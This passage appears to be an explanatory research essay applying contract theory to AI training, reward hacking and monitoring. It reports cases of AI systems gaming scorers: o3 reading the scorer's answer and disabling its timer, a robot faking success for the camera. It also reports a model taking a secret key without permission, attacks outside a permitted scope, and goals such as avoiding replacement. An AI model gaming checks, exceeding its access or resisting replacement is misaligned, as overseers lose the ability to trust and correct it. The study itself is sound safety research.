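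The model also implies that a measure can correlate with the goal and still be a poor basis for rewards. A company's accounting earnings and its share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings would still encourage them to ignore the long run, as Gibbons explains. Correlation caused by outside events does not predict the effect of a bonus. By contrast, training acts directly on correlations among an AI model's own outputs, as the covariance rule shows.

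### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the performance measure, and J₂(π) the average under the principal's true values. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

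J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A switch from π to π′ would then raise the score and leave the principal worse off. The definition requires only that such a pair exist, not that the agent find the best policy or even make that switch.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no change that raises the score can lower the value to the owner.

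Wrong weights can be harmless too. A reward that counts every room equally is still unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot scores higher by cleaning the other two rooms than by cleaning the kitchen alone, even though those two are worth only 2.5 together.

An unhackable reward can still permit neglect. If the reward gives one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only those two rooms scores 2, the same as one that cleans the whole house. The definition of unhackability allows changes that make the outcome worse without changing the score, which is how an unrewarded quality can drift during training.

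The safe examples also depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If it can instead choose the probability of cleaning each room, the reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, one time in ten, scores 0.1 on average. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth ten times as much to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem for a set of policies that includes every small adjustment to some policy. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy in the set the same value. For a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable reward that differs from the true one exists under mild conditions. Reinforcement fine-tuning shifts probabilities by small amounts, so it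 is closer to the first case.

But the definition doesn't measure how much harm is likely. In Baker's model, if f and g differ at all in direction, an agent free to adjust every action could raise the measure while lowering the value. When the angle between them is one degree, the reward is hackable in this sense, yet the best bonus achieves 99.97 percent of the ideal surplus. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict, and uses it to compare only the optimized policy and the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest studying when a hackable reward is safe under limited optimization.

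### Sorting the documented cases

The definition covers both distortion and manipulation, so separating them requires asking what the principal got from the behavior that scored well.

| What the system did | What the principal got | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Padded medical answers to cover more of a rubric | More complete answers, with more false and irrelevant claims | Mostly distortion |
| Answered "config" to obey a limit on repeated words | The limit, but no explanation | Distortion |
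| Circled in a boat race to collect power-ups | No progress in the race | Manipulation |
| Moved a robot between the camera and the object it had to grasp | A false appearance of success | Manipulation |
| Submitted memorized answers as a compiler | Nothing usable | Manipulation |
| Looked up the official repair for a software fault | A working repair, but no evidence of skill | Depends on the purpose |

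Skalse and colleagues include the boat and the robot in their review of earlier cases. The game gave points for power-ups, so the boat earned its score without interfering with the scorer. *Reward tampering* is a narrower category of reward hacking in which the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering like any other action.

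In the last row, the answer depends on who the principal is. A company that wants its software fixed may be happy with a copied repair, but a researcher testing the model's ability learns nothing from it. Similarly, in another of the older cases, an evolved electronic circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. It may pass a laboratory test, but it is useless to anyone who needs the circuit elsewhere.

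METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes much clearer manipulation. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a numerical task. In one attempt, it searched the running software for the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled a step that the scorer needed to time o3's program. METR found reward hacking in about 30 percent of o3's attempts on one set of research tasks and in under 1 percent on a broader set. It suggested that the rates might differ because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set.

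Cheating of this kind makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 62.5 percent if the testers discard the 20 attempts. METR's June 2026 estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

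The timing of a decline in quality may also help distinguish neglect from manipulation. In the recommendation example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, distortion gradually lowers the true value after it peaks. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the score and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. A sudden collapse would fit a system finding a new way to manipulate the score, but it could also follow from an abrupt change in how the system does real work, so someone has to look at the outputs to tell which happened.

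### What holds manipulation back?

Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model covers measures that respond to activities the principal doesn't want, such as the manipulation of accounting figures. They add in a footnote that a manipulable measure can lead to exactly the same contract as a noisy one.

Gibbons's version shows why. Suppose one useful task adds 1 to both the value and the measure, while each unit of manipulation adds m to the measure alone. The best bonus is then

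b* = 1 / (1 + m²)

In Holmström's Nobel lecture, the best bonus for a noisy measure is 1/(1 + rσ²) when c″ equals 1. Manipulation therefore lowers the best bonus as much as noise does when m² equals rσ². When m is 3, the best bonus is 0.1 even if the measure has no noise. An automatic test that always gives the same result for the same input may therefore justify only a weak incentive if the agent can manipulate it.

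A noisy measure exposes the agent to risk, and a manipulable one leads the agent to waste effort. In both cases, the loss comes from a cost to the agent that the principal has to compensate for. When manipulation lowers the share of the ideal surplus from 50 to 25 percent, the wasted effort accounts for the entire fall. If manipulation took no effort up to some limit, the agent would manipulate up to that limit under any bonus but waste no effort. The principal could then set the bonus back to 1 and get 50 percent of the ideal surplus again.

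These percentages therefore don't apply to an AI system that can alter a test file with no cost of effort. The developer loses if manipulation replaces useful work, which can happen when both draw on the same budget. With the values in the third row of the earlier table, an agent with no cost of effort would spend its whole budget on manipulation.

#### Deterrents for people

Labor, conscience and the fear of being caught make manipulation harder for people, and the model can represent this as a higher cost for that action. If manipulation in the second row cost nine times as much as useful work, the best bonus would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the share of the ideal surplus from 25 to 45 percent. If it cost a ninth as much, the results would be the same as in the third row.

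These deterrents often fail. Gibbons gives three examples from American companies. Managers at Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted shipments and paid early for services to make profits grow steadily. Salespeople at Dun & Bradstreet were accused of overstating customers' past use of its credit reports to sell them larger subscriptions. Mechanics at Sears, whose pay depended on repair profits, persuaded customers to authorize unnecessary work. The last two cases led to lawsuits and to action by California officials, so the threat of punishment was real but did not prevent the behavior.

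Employers seem to consider the risk of manipulation when they design bonuses. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) studied contracts for car dealership managers, using separate indicators of each performance measure's risk, distortion and potential for manipulation. Firms appeared to use the best available measure for the main bonus, and the weight they gave it depended on these properties.

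#### Deterrents for an AI system

The effort a shortcut takes does little to deter a model, because the shortcut may use fewer tokens than doing the task properly. Even a long search for a shortcut has no downside for the model unless training penalizes length or the search uses up the budget.

Developers can train a model to avoid cheating, which might partly serve the purpose of a conscience. But a model's ability to identify cheating as unwanted isn't enough to prevent it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Training that rewards successful cheating may also weaken any tendency the model had to avoid it.

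If a check catches an exploit during training and scores it zero, the exploit becomes less common, whether or not the model cares about being caught. Training still rewards exploits that the check misses.

When training grades only outcomes, the share of outputs that are exploits also depends on how often the model finds an exploit compared with an honest solution. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 20 percent of attempts and exploits a flaw in the tests in 1 percent, and both score 1. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, the ratio of honest solutions to exploits is still 20 to 1 at the optimum, so exploits make up only about 5 percent of outputs once training has eliminated the failures. On a harder problem, which the model solves honestly in 0.1 percent of attempts, the same exploit would make up 91 percent.

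Manipulation should therefore spread most on problems the model can barely solve. Many developers discard problems with very low scores, but this is only a partial safeguard. If the model passes 30 percent of the time entirely by exploiting the tests, the problem looks suitably difficult. Before training begins, someone would have to check that the successes are real.

### Is there a threshold of capability?

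Wang and Huang prove that an agent with a fixed budget underinvests in qualities that aren't evaluated. They conjecture that the problem gets worse above a capability threshold B*, where the agent also spends part of its budget making its outputs harder to evaluate. They call this the *Campbell regime*. Below the threshold, in the *Goodhart regime*, the agent distorts its work but takes the evaluation as given.

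The second regime covers only some kinds of manipulation. It would include an agent that wrote deliberately convoluted programs to hide faults from a reviewer. Wang and Huang exclude changes to the evaluator's code, so o3's interference with the timer would not count.

They represent the agent's capability by its budget B. The agent first spends an amount m on degrading the evaluation, which lowers the number of qualities it covers from K₀ to K₀ − h(m). It then divides the remaining B − m among the qualities of the work. When the budget is small, each unit earns more in ordinary work, so the agent spends nothing on degradation. As the budget grows, the return to ordinary work falls, and they argue that degradation eventually becomes the better use of another unit.

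They also suggest that the principal could fall into a *capability trap*, where, beyond the threshold, a more capable agent might produce a worse result because the damage to the evaluation outweighs the additional work. They think this would explain in economic terms a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. The relative returns to the agent's options would change without any change in its aims.

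Wang and Huang present these claims as conjectures and state that they have not verified in general that the net benefit of degradation rises steadily with the budget. They also assume that evaluation does not cover more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable. Their reason is that complex outputs are harder to judge. This is plausible for a long program, but a capable system might also supply a proof that a machine can check.

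The conjecture has a more basic problem. In the paper's main model, removing a quality from the evaluation takes away the agent's reward for it, λrᵢ, and adds nothing, so the agent would be spending m to lower its own payoff. However large its budget, it would do best by spending nothing on degradation, so the stated objective does not produce a threshold.

An agent could gain by degrading the evaluation if the evaluator gave credit for qualities it could not judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work with a budget of e scores 2√e. For 9 units of budget, the agent can instead make its work impossible to judge and receive a default score of 10. An agent with 4 units has too few to do this, so it works honestly and scores 4. With 16 units, honest work would score 8, so the agent takes the default. With 36 units, honest work scores 12, so the agent works honestly again. It degrades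 the evaluation only when its budget is between 9 and 25 units. More capability therefore first encourages degradation and then removes the reason for it. The missing part of the proof would have to rule out this possibility.

Pinter's model does have a threshold, but the threshold depends on the assumption that agents value an unauthorized score for its own sake. Wang and Huang would need a similar assumption about what the agent gains from a poorer evaluation.

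The older experiments also give reason to doubt that the threshold is high. The robot that moved between the camera and its target made its work harder to judge, and Skalse and colleagues trace that case to 2017, long before today's language models. Training can find such a trick by trial and error if it is within reach, without any agent comparing the returns on degradation and work.

Wang and Huang propose testing the conjecture by measuring manipulation as capability rises. Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol looked up official repairs far more often at higher effort, comes close to this test, but its software tests could still correctly detect whether a copied repair worked. A better test would give the same evaluator work from models of increasing ability and have experts check whether the evaluator's mistakes became more common and more favorable to the models.

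## Which parts of an employment contract have no counterpart in training?

An employer offers a contract, a worker with other options decides whether to accept it, and either side can go to court if the other breaks it. Economists assume all of this, and each assumption affects which contract is best. In training, a developer writes a reward and a program applies it, and the AI model has no offer to accept or decline. Most of these assumptions therefore don't apply, which changes some of the theory's recommendations.

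### Dislike of risk

If a worker doesn't mind risk, noise no longer lowers the best bonus, which is then the same as the one given earlier for a noise-free test:

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

In the earlier example with a cross-effect of 0.5, the bonus is 0.5 without risk aversion, compared with about 0.29 when there is enough noise and risk aversion for rσ² to equal 1. Even without risk aversion, the bonus stays below 1, the full value of the task, because it displaces unmeasured work.

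Training is close to risk-neutral because its objective averages the scores. Scoring the same answer 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same effect on average as always scoring it 0.5.

Differences between outputs can also lead training to favor risk. Suppose a model has a cautious style, in which every answer scores 0.5, and a bold style, in which half the answers score 1 and half score 0. A worker who disliked risk would choose the cautious style, since both have the same average score. But if e^(1/β) is 4, as in the earlier programming example, training multiplies the weight of the cautious style by 2 and that of the bold style by 2.5, because it makes the bold style's successes much more common.

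A reward model's errors also differ from luck. A worker's good and bad luck tend to even out over the years, but a reward model that overrates a certain phrase will do so every time, and training can exploit the error. A developer may therefore still have a reason to train less hard on an inaccurate measure, even though the model being trained isn't averse to risk.

### Freedom to refuse

A worker can refuse a job, so the employer must offer a deal that the worker expects to be at least as good as the alternatives. The deal must cover the worker's cost of effort, through base pay if not through the bonus, and the employer takes that cost into account when setting the bonus. A model cannot turn down a training run. It may refuse a user's request, but training can strengthen or weaken that habit.

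The formula above assumes that the employer covers the cost. The table shows the results when the employer doesn't, using the invented cost function from earlier with a cross-effect of 0.5. For a language model, the cost can represent the KL penalty, for which no one has to be compensated. The benefit is t₁ + t₂ if the values of the tasks add up, or 2√(t₁t₂) if the job is worthless without both tasks. These results are derived from the model, not from experiments.

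| Bonus on task 1 | Efforts | Benefit if the tasks add up | That benefit minus the cost | Benefit if the job needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.375 | (1.5, 0.75) | 2.25 | 3.66 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | (1.67, 0.67) | 2.33 | 3.67 | 2.11 |
| 0.75 | (2, 0.5) | 2.50 | 3.63 | 2.00 |
| 1 | (2.33, 0.33) | 2.67 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 1.5 | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

If the values of the two tasks are simply added together, an employer who covers the cost does best with a bonus of 0.5. Subtracting the cost raises the figures at first because this agent likes some work, which makes the cost of that work negative. A developer who covers no cost gains from every increase in the bonus, even after the agent has stopped doing task 2. If the job needs both tasks, however, the developer does best with a bonus of 0.375, and any bonus above 0.75 is worse than none. The developer's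 case for a weak incentive therefore depends on how badly it needs the unmeasured quality.

A developer may still want to count the KL penalty as a cost, representing damage to the model's other abilities, because some experiments found that the divergence it measures predicts how much a model forgets.

Ordinary contract theory applies again when the agent runs AI systems for profit, because the work costs the agent money and the agent can decline the job. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend, and that keeps whatever it saves. If the principal pays by the token, this agent gains by being verbose. If the principal pays a share of the result, the agent switches from one model to another at a threshold share.

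### Limits on fines

Courts limit how much an employer can fine a worker, and most workers couldn't pay large fines anyway. These limits can make incentives more expensive for the employer. Suppose that working hard costs a risk-neutral worker 10 and raises the chance of success from 25 to 75 percent. The worker will work hard if success pays 20 more than failure. An employer who can impose fines could pay 15 for success and charge 5 for failure, which gives the worker 10 on average and exactly covers the effort. Without fines, the employer has to pay 20 for success and nothing for failure. The worker then gets 15 on average, 5 more than the effort costs.

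A training reward transfers no money, so the developer saves nothing by giving smaller rewards. A score can also act as a penalty without being negative. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so an output that scores zero becomes less probable if the others in its group score higher, and adding ten points to every score has no effect.

Developers can still choose to limit penalties themselves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for partial progress on a mathematics problem. An attempt loses 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the answer and 0.5 for failing to present a final answer in the required format, but its total cannot fall below zero. An attempt that earns 0.4 for progress but breaks the format rule scores zero whether or not it also goes in circles, so the reward no longer discourages the repetition.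 An employer has the same problem with a worker who has already lost the whole bonus.

In the economic model, a bonus for success and an equal fine for failure give the same incentive, because base pay can make up the difference. In training, rewards and penalties may have different effects. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcing successful outputs makes a model's outputs less varied, while penalizing failed ones spreads their probability over the alternatives.

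In economic theory, selling the business to the worker solves many incentive problems, provided the worker is not risk-averse and can afford to buy it. The worker then keeps all the profit and has every reason to make good decisions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to giving an AI system the true human utility function. Nobody can write that function down, so the paper suggests rewarding a system for some of the wider results of its work. A program that labels photographs on a social network, for example, could also earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose some for bad publicity.

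An AI system would not need to be compensated for the risk in broad measures such as revenue, but the developer would have trouble learning from them. If a better way of labeling photographs raises revenue by a hundredth of its standard deviation, the developer needs about 10,000 independent observations to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. Noise therefore slows training, whereas in the economic model it makes the contract more expensive.

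### Wants the employer did not choose

Pay motivates a worker who already wants money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a designer and an AI agent in principle share a goal, because the designer sets it. They argue that a conflict still arises when the reward differs from what people value, since the system then scores well on its reward even when this makes the human worse off. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) similarly contrasts the classical agent, which maximizes its own utility under a contract, with an AI system, which is asked to maximize a given objective using the information it receives.

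Several other works from 2026 hold that delegation can go wrong without any self-interest. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, identify three causes:

- **An incomplete objective:** an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly closes them unresolved.
- **Different information:** the agent relies on a supplier's web page that the principal never saw and would not have trusted.
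- **Hidden action:** the principal sees that the agent placed forty orders but not why.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI agent has no inherent values, and that misalignment comes from a badly specified objective or from unequal information. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states that divergence doesn't require "psychological self-interest". *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers a shopping assistant that recommends more expensive products to users it infers are wealthy. The paper treats the assistant as a function that takes a user's details and the prices and returns a recommendation, and assumes neither intentions nor a utility function.

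These works support using agency theory to diagnose problems, but some express doubt about its usual remedy, incentives. Darapaneni and colleagues write that aligning interests through incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) similarly argues that pay and penalties rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that building it in could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. For instance, an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

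This objection applies to offering a finished model money, not to the training reward. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common whether or not the model wants anything. Stated payoffs can also influence a finished model. Malenfant found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the payoffs in its instructions almost exactly, while other models did not. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* therefore proposes measuring how strongly an agent responds to a contract, arguing that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it.

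Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. No incentive scheme would help in such cases. But the model that answered "config" in Yoon and colleagues' experiment could explain the code before training, so incompetence can't account for that failure.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* disputes that AI agents have no wants, citing evidence that language models acquire goals nobody gave them, such as avoiding replacement. Most of that evidence comes from test scenarios, some designed so that the model's goal conflicts with its developers' plans. If such goals arise in ordinary use, the developer faces something like the employer's problem, except that training may have produced the unwanted goal.

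### Terms that nobody wrote down

A court can enforce a bonus only if it can verify the measure, so employers have difficulty promising pay for good judgement. Training has no such restriction, because the training code always delivers the reward. The developer can reward anything that a person, a program or another model can score, and can change the reward without the model's consent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a future system able to resist such changes might have to be "bought out", much as a worker may want compensation for giving up a favorable contract.

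Enforcement gives employment contracts implied terms, which a reward lacks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on boxes carried, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. A person paid by the box would walk around it, because the contract implicitly forbids damaging the vase. A worker who broke it could lose money or future jobs, or feel guilty.

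Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will have to draw on norms outside the reward. What these norms require depends on the situation, rather than on a fixed list of rules. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, and wrong again if the patients believe the vase is sacred.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's explanation, a worker is careful because she knows the norm and would be penalized for violating it. They wrote before today's language models, which learn a great deal about human norms from text during pretraining. But o3 cheated even though it recognized, when METR asked, that this went against the user's intentions. The developer still has to detect violations and penalize them during training.

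### Training less hard

The economist's first remedy for neglect is a smaller bonus. In training, the closest equivalent is to stop earlier or use a stronger KL penalty. In 2022, Gao and co-authors tested how far training should go. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, and trained a model against less accurate reward models that had learned from the gold model's choices. As the trained model moved away from the reference model, its gold score first rose and then fell.

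*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the early part of that curve as growing with the square root of the KL divergence, K. An invented curve with this shape, 2√K − K/2, rises to 2 when K is 4, falls to 1.5 when K is 9, and reaches zero when K is 16. The benefit in the last column of the earlier table also rises and then falls to zero, but it does so because the measure omits a task, whereas in these experiments the reward model makes mistakes.

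Aouad and colleagues asked how the best stopping point depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theory, the true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and p is the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The average gain in quality can then be no more than

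σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is about 7.6, so the limit stops rising once K exceeds 7.6. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the limit would keep rising until K reached 14.5, and the largest possible gain would increase from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. More data therefore justifies harder training, but the benefit grows very slowly.

To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its choices. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, and it also worked when they made some of the choices random. The experiment is a good test of how errors from limited data affect training, but it is less useful for studying neglect, because its comparisons reflect everything that counts as quality. If people comparing answers never look at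 some aspect of quality, collecting more of their choices won't reveal it.

The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against a smaller judge and then evaluated it with a stronger one. Penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to similar reward hacking. According to the paper, Gao and co-authors had also seen no measurable benefit from the penalty. One possible reason is that even the strongest of these penalties is weak. With a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of an output by about 22,000 for each additional point of score.

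*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned training with a KL constraint stayed stable, while a method that encourages varied outputs often over-optimized. With that method, a model with 2.8 billion parameters deteriorated badly, while a smaller and a larger model did not immediately collapse at about the same divergence from the starting model. A developer therefore can't choose one safe divergence for every model.

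A stronger penalty also sacrifices some of the improvement that training was meant to produce. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, the success rate barely changed under the KL penalty that preserved answer quality. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training with a KL penalty nears its optimum, making bad outputs rarer usually lowers the average return.

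Better measurement can allow longer training instead. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, the score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. In his method, a language model regularly checks the outputs for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor and writes penalties for them. The penalties allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results. Without them, some of the habits spread to most responses and even to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

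### Leaving a measurable quality unrewarded

Under multitask theory, the best contract sometimes has no bonus, even for something that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI, suggesting that a developer may have to weaken or omit a self-driving car's reward for speed if the only ways to reward cooperation with other drivers are unreliable.

Ryu and colleagues' experiments with rubrics offer some support. A judge without the rubric rarely preferred the model trained on the standard rubric to the original model, so not rewarding rubric coverage at all would have been better than rewarding only coverage. Rewarding both coverage and precision was better still, since the judge usually preferred the resulting model to the original.

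Dropping a reward in training also has a different effect from paying a fixed wage. The contractor on a fixed wage still works eight hours and divides them as the homeowner asks. If a developer stops rewarding speed, the model is no more available for other work and keeps roughly the reference model's habits, except where the remaining rewards change them. Leaving out a reward is therefore a good option mainly when the model already does that part of the job well enough, or will do it when a user asks.

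### Dividing the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The worker in the first job can then earn large bonuses without neglecting the hard-to-measure tasks, which belong to a colleague on a fixed wage. A developer can similarly train a separate model or adapter for each kind of task.

Dividing tasks between agents works only if the tasks are separate, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that they often aren't. A robot that fetches coffee must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room, and a developer can't assign the coffee to one robot and the safety to another.

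Every division of a job also adds a handover. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each agent in a chain loses 3 percent of what the principal intended, a chain of five loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten about 26 percent. The 3 percent is an assumption, and real losses would depend on how well each agent checks the work it receives. But dividing a job so that one model doesn't neglect part of it can lead to misunderstandings between several models instead.

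### Agents that know more than their principals

Agency models produce definite answers only for closely specified situations. The best bonus is 0.5 in the example above, zero for the home contractor, and 1.5 if the two tasks help each other. A developer has to know which situation applies before using one of these answers.

Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and few consider an agent that reasons better than the principal. A model in which the agent can only do useful work or neglect it would not have included what o3 did when it disabled the timing of its own program. An economist could add that action afterwards, but then the conclusion that the agent might cheat would follow almost directly from the addition. The theory offers little help with foreseeing the action, which is the difficult part.

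Greater ability also makes supervision harder. Kolt observes that principals often hire agents for knowledge the principals lack, so they can never fully check the work. AI agents may also work at superhuman speed and scale. A second AI system could monitor the first, but Kolt warns that it could fail in the same ways, and that people might trust the pair too much. Shutting an agent down can also cause harm if important work depends on it.

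Because they expect nothing from incentive pay, Darapaneni and colleagues turn to human review and to limits on what an agent may do. They model the average cost of an agent's actions as

c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + k·a)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and k measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. With k at 1.5, the best share of unreviewed actions is 78 percent if h is 0.3 times the cost of a review, and 8 percent if it is 0.8 times. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, someone should review every action. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system.

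## Does being able to inspect a model remove the hidden-action problem?

Inspecting a model removes the hidden-action problem only when someone can tell from the records whether the model did the work properly. The homeowner sees little more than the finished house, while an AI developer can save every command a model ran, every word of reasoning it wrote, and every *activation* (a number the network computes as it processes text). But reading these records costs money, and nobody yet knows how to interpret all of them.

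### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asks when extra information about a worker's conduct can improve a contract. In his example, a repairman maintains a machine, and the owner sees only how long it runs before it breaks down. A long run suggests careful work but may be luck. If the owner could see the repairman's effort, he could require the right amount and penalize anything less. With Holmstrom's numbers, the repairman supplies 0.5 units of effort if his pay can depend only on the running time, and 1 unit if the owner can see his effort. Seeing the effort also raises a combined measure of both parties' welfare from 0.56 to 0.75.

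Now suppose the owner can't see the repairman's effort but can find out which part of the machine failed. This also helps, because she can pay him more if the part was outside his control.

In general, the principal sees an outcome x and considers using a further signal y. The signal is uninformative if

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

where f is the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent's action is a. Only h depends on the action, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. Holmstrom proves that a signal can make both parties better off if and only if it is informative, however noisy it is. This is the *informativeness principle*, which economists regard as the most robust result in the field, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*.

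Holmström gives an insurance example in his Nobel lecture. A burglary is evidence that the homeowner took too few precautions, so the insurer should charge a deductible. If precautions affect only the chance of a burglary, the size of the loss adds no evidence, and the deductible shouldn't depend on it.

The principle suggests that a developer should want records, because a log can show whether a program that passes its tests was written honestly or copied.

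The proof ignores the cost of obtaining the signal. Holmstrom notes that a principal can save money by investigating only after bad outcomes, or at random. If an investigation reveals the action exactly and penalties can be unlimited, very rare checks are enough. Rare checks work less well in GRPO, which divides scores by their standard deviation. If a check catches one cheating output in a group of 16 and the other 15 have equal scores, the cheating output gets a normalized score of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000, so a developer can't make up for rare checks with enormous penalties.

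The proof also assumes that the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because the principal can pay for results instead. But these models let pay depend on the full value of the results. If the measure used in training leaves out part of that value, a record may supply the missing part and help set rewards, even though training is close to risk-neutral. In the earlier two-task example, measuring the second task doubled the share of the ideal surplus achieved, even though the agent was indifferent to risk.

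The main reason to use records in AI training is therefore that the measure misses some of what the developer wants. If a program can check a mathematical proof, and a correct proof is all the developer wants, a record of how the model found it adds nothing useful to the reward.

### Action logs

An action log lists the commands a model ran, the files it changed and the responses it received. It can show manipulation that a test score doesn't show, such as o3's interference with how its program was timed.

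OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment with such records. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and removed the final turn of each conversation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final turn, while another model simulated the software tools they used. A language model acting as a monitor rated the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

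The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at level 3 and 73 of Sol's, and none at level 4. OpenAI's production monitor also reads written reasoning, but in all four examples OpenAI published, the actions alone reveal the misconduct. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. A check of whether Astra had found the cause of the duplicates would have missed this.

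Awareness of being tested may partly explain why Astra behaved better. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level-3 flags than Sol.

Serious misconduct is rare, so finding it takes a lot of work. If 34 of the 54,218 turns contained a real violation, a monitor that caught 90 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other turns would raise about 31 correct alarms and 542 false ones. People would have to review about 19 flagged turns for each violation they found. The monitor also uses computation, and OpenAI describes the cost of monitoring Astra's use of tools outside the company as significant.

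A log often doesn't show why a model acted as it did. OpenAI points out that when a model does poorly on safety research, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or held back. Neglect is also harder to find than manipulation, because a check the model never ran leaves no entry in the log.

### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can help explain its actions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of runs likely to produce this behavior, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning but often went beyond it. Someone who saw only its actions could not have known that it had considered the scope.

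Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 publicly available reasoning models reason faithfully. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or information about the grader. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of those with a hint. Young then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

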